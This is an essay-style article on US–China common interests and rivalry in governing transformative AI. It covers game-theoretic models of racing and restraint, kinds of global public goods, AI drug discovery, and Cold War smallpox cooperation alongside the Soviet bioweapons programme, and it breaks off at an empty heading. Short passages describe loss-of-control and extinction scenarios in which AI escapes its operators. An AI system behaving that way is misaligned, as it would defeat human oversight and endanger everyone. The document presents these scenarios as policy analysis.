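# Shared interests and conflicts between great powers in the governance of transformative AI

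## What do the great powers want from advanced AI, and where do their aims meet or clash?

A great power is a state that can shape the international order by its own strength. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the term mainly refers to the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable systems. The two governments clash over trade, technology and territory, but they also want some of the same things from AI and have reason to fear some of the same disasters. Scholars and officials disagree about whether these common interests give them reason to coordinate, for instance by agreeing on rules, sharing results or slowing down together.

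Much of the debate concerns AI more powerful than any that exists. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy, science and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI, and the White House announced that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed with President Donald Trump to use it too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who speaks of SI may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. Researchers mostly use the narrower sense.

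### The technology and the gap between the two countries

The leading AI systems of December 2026 write and test software, carry out computer tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove new theorems. The change has been quick. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the research group METR, which found in February 2025 that AI could complete tasks of about 15 minutes by itself, up from 30 seconds in March 2023.

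Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of the strongest models, and Chinese developers follow closely. The best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi scored 337 points and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the gap was about three months. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

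Other measures give somewhat different answers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when Kimi came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google and behind only one from Anthropic. All these figures compare public models, and laboratories in either country may have stronger private ones, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. The gap in chips looks much larger. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

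### Shared goods, shared dangers and prizes for one

Some of what governments want from AI is a shared good, an outcome that rivals each value for themselves and can enjoy together. If a laboratory in Boston uses AI to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients in Chengdu can benefit as well. Cheap energy and faster economic growth are also shared goods. A shared good need not be a public good, which one party can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from anyone. Published scientific knowledge is close to a public good, but a new drug is not, because each dose goes to one patient and the maker can refuse to sell it.

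Both governments talk readily about growth from AI. In November 2026, at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies, Xi described the digital economy and AI as "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Trump told the same gathering that AI was "almost completely good", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that he also called it the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution, a description close to the definition of transformative AI. China aims to have a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035, according to its foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. The two countries' shared interest in cures is clear even without official statements, since people in both get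 cancer and grow old. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi did list health among the fields for wider cooperation, along with trade, agriculture and tourism, but the official account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI.

Both sides have reason to fear three main dangers, each of which could harm one country even if the other caused it. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The second is AI-aided terrorism, in which a small group uses AI to do what once took a state's resources, such as designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. The third is accidental war, which could begin if a military system misread a signal and acted before any officer had time to check.

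When Xi discusses the danger of AI, he usually says that it must remain "under human control". He used the phrase at the White House on 24 September 2026, in remarks that The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported alongside Trump's resistance to curbs. In Xi's fullest speech on the subject, in Shanghai that July, the phrase came at the end of a list of laws, monitoring and emergency systems meant to prevent "abuses and malicious use", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). It therefore covers both criminals who misuse AI and AI systems that escape their operators' control, and a foreign government can endorse it without deciding which it means.

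Trump's statements on AI have varied. In early September 2026 he called fears of AI a hoax, and later that month he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. A few hours before receiving Xi, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", apparently meaning that the Department of Justice and existing law were protection enough. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports all three remarks. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he still opposed robust regulation. The most cooperative words attributed to him, that the two countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI", come from the Chinese government's account of the September talks. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning, so this quotation is weaker evidence of American aims than his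 public statements.

The topics officials chose to discuss are better evidence that the United States and China share some fears about AI. Before the May summit, according to an analysis from Fudan University that cites *The Wall Street Journal*, the two sides had narrowed the topics to three risks, beginning with unexpected failures or loss of control. Asia Times (2026) described plans for a later dialogue on models that could reshape military power, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upend labour markets. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The two governments seem to disagree more about what to do about AI's dangers beyond their own borders than about whether AI is dangerous.

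The United States and China also have some aims that only one of them can achieve, most clearly a technological lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent argued more defensively that American laboratories had to keep their lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials rarely speak of winning. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and Sun objected to letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources. These statements may be sincere, but they are also what one would expect from the side that trails and wants an end to American controls on chip sales. The rivals also cannot both hold disputed territory, and Xi ranks Taiwan, the self-governing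 island that China claims, as the most important issue between the two countries.

How much weight each of these interests deserves depends on what one expects AI to become. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first state to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military and economic superiority to disarm every opponent easily. They argue that AI systems will at some point do most AI research. Progress would then depend on the quality of the AI a country already has, so the leader would improve faster, and even a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would use that advantage to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. On this view, a lead of three months could be decisive, and staying ahead matters more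 than any cure AI might produce.

The argument assumes that the builders can keep control of what they build. Holders of the extinction doctrine accept most of the forecast but reject that assumption. They expect superintelligence to escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, in which case nobody wins the race and the shared danger outweighs everything else. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large part of human work without overturning the balance of power or threatening human survival. A three-month lead would then matter about as much as a short lead in any other industry, and growth would be the main thing at stake. Neither government has fully adopted any of these views. Trump's line about winning fits the dominance doctrine, but he also calls AI almost completely good and wants it left alone, which sounds closer to the optimists about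 replacement.

### From zero-sum to mixed motives

In a zero-sum situation, whatever one party gains, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum, and so is dividing a fixed piece of land if the parties care only about the land. The parties have nothing to negotiate, since any change that helps one hurts the other. In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two firms negotiating a contract both want a deal, but each wants better terms for itself.

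The United States and China have both shared and conflicting interests in AI, and both leaders describe relations this way. In Beijing in May, Xi said that both countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", according to a transcript that Senate Democrats (2026) published. Trump said in September that the two could achieve much if they focused on "our common interests". Even over Taiwan, they share an interest in avoiding a war, which would be ruinous for both. A single decision can involve both shared and competing interests. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown and warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both states want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for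 global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

States with mixed interests can behave in different ways, as two simple games show. The games differ in only one respect but lead to opposite advice. Suppose that each state, without knowing the other's choice, either restrains itself by holding back its most powerful systems until tests show they are safe, or races to build them as fast as it can. In the tables, the first number is the value of the result to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

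The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is better by one point in either case, and the same holds for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Better information about the rival's intentions would not help, since racing has the higher payoff even when the rival is certain to hold back. In a game played once, only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking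 an agreement, can lead both to restrain themselves.

Now add a shared danger. Suppose that a race by either state, or by both, brings a risk of disaster that costs each of them 2 points on average. Subtracting 2 from every result except mutual restraint gives a trust dilemma:

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

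If China restrains itself, the United States now gets 3 from restraint and 2 from racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 0 rather than −1. Each state prefers to restrain itself if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but are tempted to leave for a passing hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

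The better choice for the United States therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that American officials assign to China restraining itself. Restraint is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and racing is worth 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than one half. If the shared danger subtracts *D* points instead of 2, the condition becomes *p* > 1/*D*. With a danger of 4, any chance of Chinese restraint above one in four is enough. With a danger of 1 or less, no degree of trust is enough, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

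The payoffs depend on what officials believe, and they may disagree about every term. An official who thinks the risk of disaster is a hoax sets *D* near zero and sees a prisoner's dilemma. An official who takes the risk seriously but expects the winner to dominate the world may see one too. If racing alone were worth 10 points instead of 4 before subtracting *D*, then *D* would have to exceed 7 for restraint to be the better response to a rival's restraint. The tables also treat each state as a single actor making one choice, whereas real governments contain factions and deal with their rivals repeatedly.

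### Two questions about shared goods

A benefit that both states want changes their incentives only if it depends on what they do. If AI will produce a cancer cure worth 5 points to each country, whoever builds the AI and however fast, every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rises by 5. Racing is still better by one point whatever the rival does, so the cure doesn't change what either state should do. But if the cure arrives only when both cooperate, perhaps because it needs medical data from both populations, only the payoffs for mutual restraint rise by 5. Mutual restraint is then worth 8 to each state, compared with 4 for racing while the other holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

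Whether common interests lead rivals to coordinate thus depends on two questions. The first is whether a shared good gives a state any reason to coordinate with its rival, when it might instead pursue the good alone or wait for the rival to supply it. The second is whether that reason, if it exists, outweighs distrust, the appeal of a lead, and the fear that the rival will gain more from the same success.

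## If both sides want cures, do they need to coordinate?

Two governments can want the same thing and have nothing to negotiate. The political scientist Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, called this harmony. Each side follows its own policy without regard for the others, and that policy automatically helps the others reach their goals. Under harmony, he wrote, "cooperation is unnecessary". Governments cooperate when their policies would otherwise conflict and they adjust them to be more compatible. If nobody tries to adjust, the result is discord. A government can adjust without a treaty or even a conversation, for example by changing a policy on its own to spare a partner some harm.

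A shared wish for an Alzheimer's cure therefore doesn't settle whether Washington and Beijing need to cooperate. If an American laboratory's search already serves Chinese patients, neither government needs to change its policies. But such harmony is rare in world politics, and Keohane used trade to show why. Free trade gives consumers cheap imports and exporters larger markets, but imports also hurt particular industries. Governments protect the influential ones, which shifts the cost to foreigners. The same could happen in medicine if each government favoured its own drug makers, even though patients in both countries would be better off with whichever drug worked best.

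### Whose effort counts

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. Four of his types matter most here: single best effort, aggregate effort, weakest link and mutual restraint. The table compares them using invented numbers. It shows the results for the United States, and China's mirror them. The good is worth 10 points to each country, and a country that acts to supply it gives up 6 points. For the aggregate type, each country's effort supplies half of the good.

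| Type of good | Neither acts | Only the US acts | Only China acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| **Aggregate effort** | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Weakest link** | 0 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| **Mutual restraint** (to act is to hold back) | 0 | −6 | 0 | 4 |

The first and last columns are the same in every row. The two countries' common interest is equally strong throughout, but their incentives differ a great deal.

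With a single best effort, everyone benefits if one country succeeds. The United States gains 4 by acting alone if China does nothing, but gains 10 if it leaves the work to China. Other countries can free-ride, but the good still gets supplied. Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example, and the United States has changed an asteroid's orbit in a test it ran alone, according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024). Coordination matters when each capable country waits for another to pay, which is why Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of Barrett's work, expected such goods to be undersupplied without it. It also matters when the cost exceeds what any single country would gain. At a cost of 14, neither country would act alone, though the good is worth 20 to the two together, so they would have to share the cost.

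In an aggregate effort, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, only the total contribution matters. The United States does better by not contributing whether or not China does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Countries therefore need to agree on contributions and penalize those that fall short. Barrett contrasted the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which threatened non-members with trade sanctions, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate, which bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly objected that the design of the treaties explains only part of the difference, because substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap and clean energy was not. The table supports his objection, since each country would contribute whatever the other did if acting cost 4 points instead of 6.

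Disease eradication is a weakest-link good: it depends on the country that does least, since one remaining reservoir can reinfect everyone. A conference of health officials reached this conclusion about smallpox in 1960, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*. A country gains nothing by free-riding, because staying out spoils the result for itself as well, so the game is a trust dilemma. Unequal countries have a further problem. If eradication is worth 5 points to a poor country and costs it 6, it will stay out unless somebody pays it more than 1 point to join. Each rich country would pay that to secure its own gain of 4 points, but would prefer that another rich country pay, and UNDP notes that the temptation to leave it to others grows with the number of rich countries. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, considers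 it most likely that either countries need assurance about one another or the last holdout needs an incentive.

Countries supply mutual restraint by not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. In the table, a state that holds back gives up 6 points of gains from a technology to preserve safety worth 10, which either state can ruin. Every state capable of building the technology has to take part, but no others do. According to Barrett's summary of the types, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, nobody has to raise money for restraint, but it is hard to enforce. A state could free ride by building in secret while its rivals hold back. If being the only builder also brings a lead worth 5 points, that state gets 5 instead of the 4 it would get from restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

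Barrett's remaining type, the common standard, is the easiest to sustain. Once enough countries measure time or build oil tankers the same way, the rest usually want to join.

### Discovery, eradication and restraint

Medicine involves several of these types at once. Discovering a drug takes only one success, anywhere in the world. Eradicating an infectious disease requires every country to eliminate it. Holding back a dangerous technology, such as an AI system that might help someone design a pathogen, requires restraint from every state able to build it.

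During the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccine development went remarkably well, but efforts to control the virus went badly. UNDP classes the science behind the vaccines as a single best effort. The US National Institutes of Health had spent $17.2 billion on vaccine technologies over the previous two decades, and scientists sequenced the virus and published its genome for anyone to use. American regulators authorised a vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, nine months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, whereas a new vaccine usually takes 5 to 10 years. This happened even though some governments tried to lure foreign developers to their own side. Controlling the virus was a weakest-link problem because, as *The Corona-Pandemic* puts it in game-theoretic terms, an outbreak in one country endangers all the others. Rich countries ordered far more doses than they needed, while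 poorer countries had to wait for theirs.

So the discovery happened despite the rivalry, but the rivalry did nothing to spread the result. A government's incentive to help foreign patients is even weaker when a disease isn't infectious, such as Alzheimer's, because treating them doesn't protect its own citizens from catching it.

### Open tools and patented drugs

Whether one success serves everyone depends on whether its owner can keep others out. Current AI medicine includes cases at both ends.

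AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers need these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs, and finding a single one by experiment could take a year or more. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research centre, put the predictions in a free database, which now contains over 200 million structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025). The database is about as close to a global public good as AI has come, and one company and a research institute created it without any agreement between Washington and Beijing.

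DeepMind has shared its later work less freely. It offers non-commercial researchers a server for AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs. In February 2026, its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger drug-discovery system, IsoDDE, and kept the method secret. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details", as quoted in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* (2026). But Gabriele Corso, who helped develop an open rival called Boltz-2, expects others to match and pass IsoDDE with data already available.

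Drugs such as rentosertib are easier to withhold than databases. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the last stage of testing before approval. The company describes it as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. One of Insilico's AI systems searched biological data for a protein that drives the scarring and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Another generated molecules to block it.

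The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. The earlier trial divided 71 patients at 22 sites in China into four groups. After 12 weeks, patients taking the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to the July announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026). The new trial will follow 320 patients for a year, which should settle whether the effect is real and lasts.

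If rentosertib works, the knowledge behind it will already be public, since Insilico's scientists published the target, the chemistry and the trial results in journals. But the law firm Steptoe identifies two American patents, one on a family of compounds that includes rentosertib and one on ways of using them to block an enzyme. While those patents last, Insilico can refuse to let anyone else sell the drug in the United States and can set a price many patients cannot pay. The patents name only human inventors, as American law requires, but Steptoe raises the possibility that a court might one day find that the AI did the inventing, which could invalidate such a patent. Copies of AI-designed drugs would then become cheaper, though companies would have less reason to pay for the trials.

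Rentosertib also shows that the search for a cure doesn't need to follow national lines. Insilico issues its announcements from Massachusetts, its shares trade in Hong Kong, and a physician at Peking Union Medical College Hospital leads the trial. Investors, regulators and doctors in both systems had their own reasons to take part.

### Competing for the same cure

Separate national efforts, even openly competing ones, can satisfy a shared wish for cures. If American and Chinese companies both look for a drug against lung scarring, patients everywhere may gain from whichever succeeds, and competition may produce the drug sooner. Patents and export bans weaken this argument, because a government that fears being denied a drug cannot rely on its rival to develop it. But its natural response is to fund its own research, which also requires no agreement about AI.

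The wish for cures can work against coordination. In the trust dilemma of the previous section, mutual restraint was worth 3 points to each state, and racing while the rival held back was worth 2. Suppose mutual restraint delays cures, and the delay lowers its value to each state from 3 points to 1. If either state races, the cures arrive on time for both, so the other payoffs stay the same. If one state holds back, the other now does better by racing, which is still worth 2, so the trust dilemma has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. People who oppose slowing AI down because patients are waiting are making this argument, and having patients in both countries strengthens it.

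### Reasons to work together anyway

Some medical questions need more patients than one country has. A disease that strikes one person in ten million has about 34 patients in the United States and 140 in China. An AI system looking for the cause could learn much more from 174 cases than from 34, and neither country can replace the other's cases by spending more. Pooling patient records also requires adjustment in Keohane's sense, because the two governments have to agree on who may see the records and in what form. The argument for pooling is much weaker for common diseases. About five million people worldwide have the condition that rentosertib treats, by an estimate in the trade publication GEN, and Insilico needs 320 of them for its trial. Researchers also disagree about whether a lack of data is what limits drug-design systems. One structural biologist wrote on social media that nobody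 outside Isomorphic knew how much private data had helped IsoDDE, and Corso doubts that data was essential.

Shared trials would save time too. A drug tested only on Chinese patients may need further tests before American regulators accept it, and repeating trials delays treatment and gives more volunteers a placebo. Common rules for designing trials and recording results would reduce this repetition. Such rules are an example of Barrett's easy case, a standard that each side has reason to keep once the other has adopted it.

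Coordination can keep two countries from paying for the same discovery. In the table, they gain 8 points between them when both pay, compared with 14 when only one does. UNDP accordingly recommends that capable countries coordinate or pool their efforts. But research often fails, so a second attempt can be worthwhile. If a project costs 4 points and has an even chance of producing a cure worth 10 to each country, a second, independent attempt raises the chance of success from one half to three quarters. That increase is worth 2.5 points to each country, or 5 in all, which is more than the attempt costs. Neither country would pay 4 to gain 2.5 for itself, however, so without coordination or a private prize such as patent income, they would make too few attempts. Good coordination would spread the attempts over different approaches, and might well increase their number.

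Poorer states have the most to gain from an agreement, since a discovery in Boston or Shanghai doesn't by itself get medicine to their clinics. Somebody has to pay for the doses, license the patents or build the factories, and each rich country would prefer that others do it. A joint fund could help, and so could rivalry if the great powers competed for influence by supplying medicine, though they might then favor the countries they most wanted as allies.

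These are good reasons for agreements about medicine. Health ministries and drug regulators could carry out nearly all of these agreements without discussing how powerful AI systems should become or how fast companies should build them, although sharing the most capable biological tools would raise questions about their military use.

The argument from survival does apply to AI itself. People must survive to benefit from cures, and a race that ends in catastrophe forfeits every cure that AI would have produced. For example, assume that cures are worth 10 points if they come soon and 9 if a joint slowdown delays them. If the slowdown gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, it is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55 points. Racing is then better only if its own chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 85.5%.

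If the cures were ten times as valuable, the slowdown would be worth 85.5 points and a race with an 80% chance would be worth 80, so the ranking and the break-even point would stay the same. Whether to slow down depends on how much danger the slowdown removes and what share of the benefit the delay destroys. Counting the lives a catastrophe would take, as well as the lost cures, strengthens the case for slowing down, but that reason comes from the danger rather than the value of the cures. Two governments could agree about the value of curing cancer and still disagree about slowing down, because one thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is close to zero.

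If the danger is real, one state's caution may not be enough to avert it. AI Impacts applied Barrett's types of global public goods to this problem and divided it into two parts. Working out how to make a superintelligent system safe is a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, because one group could solve it and publish the answer. Keeping states from racing ahead without that answer, or from seizing the benefits for themselves, requires mutual restraint. The analysis assumed that governments would run AI development. Companies now lead it, so each government would have to restrain its own firms before it could credibly promise restraint to a rival.

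## Have rival powers cooperated on shared goods before?

Rival governments have often worked together against disease, even while arming each other's enemies. The largest such effort, the campaign that eradicated smallpox, depended on both the United States and the Soviet Union. During the campaign, the Soviet Union secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that included smallpox.

### The campaign against smallpox

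According to the historian Manela in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all the wars of that period. By the late 1950s vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America, but it was still common in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Indonesia and Brazil.

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO soon after its founding, and Zhdanov's delegation was the first it had sent to the annual assembly in ten years. The assembly met in Minneapolis, so he began with Thomas Jefferson's prediction that future nations would know smallpox only from history. He proposed five years of compulsory vaccination in the affected countries, the method the Soviet Union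 had used to end smallpox at home by 1936. He also offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which would keep in hot countries with little refrigeration.

Others had proposed eradicating smallpox before Zhdanov. The WHO's regional office for the Americas voted in 1950 to attempt it there, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, and the WHO's first director general proposed a worldwide effort in 1953, according to *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*. Zhdanov's proposal came with the backing of a great power and a large supply of vaccine.

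The Soviet government had practical reasons to want smallpox eradicated. Travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year, and a global campaign would cost less than vaccinating at home forever. The government also wanted more influence at the WHO, which was then running a malaria campaign. The United States largely paid for that campaign, and the Soviet Union had no role in it. American delegates stayed silent about the smallpox plan in 1958 and again in 1959. The assembly adopted the goal but set aside no special funds. For several years the programme had an annual budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva, and four field staff for all the affected regions.

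In 1965 the United States came round to supporting smallpox eradication. The malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that he believed in international cooperation. That May he declared the United States ready to work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975, though he guaranteed no money. A year later, American delegates tried to cap the WHO's budget below the amount its director general had requested, which included $2.4 million for smallpox. Developing countries outvoted them, and the full budget passed by the narrowest margin in the organisation's history.

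The smallpox campaign began in earnest in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. An American, Donald Henderson, led it, and the US government paid his salary. Soviet officials at first objected to his appointment because the programme had been their idea. But the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, later told Henderson that they had checked him out, found him an honest scientist and would support him fully. To keep that support, Henderson publicly credited the Soviet Union with the idea and settled the matter privately when some of its vaccine proved defective. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples from the field, and diplomats from both countries pressed health officials who were slow to help.

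Vaccinating everyone against smallpox proved impractical, so teams tried to find outbreaks early and vaccinate the people nearby. They kept working through the Nigerian civil war, the 1971 war over Bangladesh and fighting in the Horn of Africa, often by negotiating access with the armies involved. Most of the more than 150,000 health workers came from the affected countries. Most people accepted vaccination, but in some places teams forced it on those who refused. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

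The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine. The United States gave about 190 million, mostly in west and central Africa, but contributed far more money and staff than the Soviet Union did. Manela puts the total cost at $98 million, about a third of it from the budgets of the WHO and other international organisations. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a brief from a Washington think tank, counts $64 million in contributed cash and goods, $28 million of it from 40 countries other than the two superpowers.

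CSIS estimates that the benefits to the world of eradicating smallpox were 400 times the costs. The United States contributed $32 million. It had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so it could recover its contribution in about two years once routine vaccination stopped. It could have recovered even the whole $98 million in five to seven years. American officials therefore had good reason to cover the Soviet Union's financial contribution themselves, but they needed Soviet vaccine because no other country had the factories to make so many doses.

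Manela also credits the campaign's low political profile. Leaders of both superpowers approved it but gave it little attention, partly because they couldn't easily use it to put pressure on other governments, as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India. This left doctors and mid-level officials, who shared a faith in modern science, free to do the work. The WHO gave them a neutral place to meet and took credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

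Rivalry also helped, because both governments wanted to impress the newly independent countries where smallpox was common. American officials defending the health programmes at home called disease and poverty the best breeding ground for communism. The two powers could pursue the same goal for opposite political reasons because vaccination protected people regardless of the motive behind it.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

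The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which became illegal when the convention took effect in 1975.

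The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence and agriculture, some to a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and some to the health ministry, whose officials were helping to run the smallpox eradication campaign. Zhdanov, who had left the health ministry in 1961, later chaired a government council on molecular biology and genetics whose members included the Ministry of Defence. The Federation of American Scientists describes the council's creation in 1972 alongside the new network of weapons facilities. That connection alone doesn't show what Zhdanov knew about the smallpox weapon.

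Smallpox was perhaps the most powerful weapon the Soviet biological weapons programme developed before it expanded, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. A weapons test probably caused an outbreak at home. In 1971, smallpox appeared in the Kazakh town of Aralsk after more than ten years without a case in the Soviet Union. Three people died and seven others fell ill, RFE/RL (2002) reported. Soviet health officials guessed that the disease had come from Afghanistan and that a fisheries biologist had caught it at a port during a research voyage on the Aral Sea. They didn't know that the military tested biological weapons on an island in that sea. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* describes a later analysis that traced the outbreak to a field test around 30 July.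 By then, a retired Russian general had admitted that an accident at the test site had killed civilians. Zilinskas also blames a weapons test, but he dates the outbreak to 1972 and counts five deaths.

In 1959 a traveller from India infected 46 people in Moscow with smallpox, and the Soviet government later sent a medical team to India to help fight the disease. Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, claims that KGB agents went with the team and brought back a virulent strain, which became the military's main smallpox weapon (Alibek and Handelman, *Biohazard*, 1999). He also argues that eradication made the weapon more attractive. In 1980 the WHO recommended an end to routine vaccination, which would leave more people vulnerable each year, and the next Soviet five-year plan listed smallpox among the weapons to improve.

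Alibek's memoir is weaker evidence than documents would be. It describes plans to put biological agents on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such warheads. The evidence for the programme as a whole is much stronger and includes Soviet leadership papers, interviews with former weapons scientists, and the Russian government's admission.

Soviet officials had several reasons to cheat. Zilinskas stresses their distrust of the American renunciation. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States was continuing in secret, and the Soviet health minister complained in 1972 that his tour of former American weapons facilities had been superficial. American agencies had fed this suspicion by using a double agent to tell Moscow, even after the renunciation and until mid-1971, that a covert American programme continued. Leitenberg doubts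 that this affected the Soviet decision. Ambitious scientists also had something to gain. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, reportedly said that nobody would fund ten drugs but that one weapon would win full support. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the programme's most influential advocate.

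Years of cooperation with the Soviet Union on smallpox did not give American officials a view inside its biological weapons laboratories. A State Department spokesman said in 1992 that the United States had known of the illegal programme for many years (quoted in Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*). But the programme's first defector, the director of a major laboratory, reached Britain only in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. His Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and agreed to allow visits to military sites, but talks on the visits had broken down by 1996. In 2014, Leitenberg wrote that three military laboratories were still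 closed to outsiders.

### Polio vaccine and folic acid

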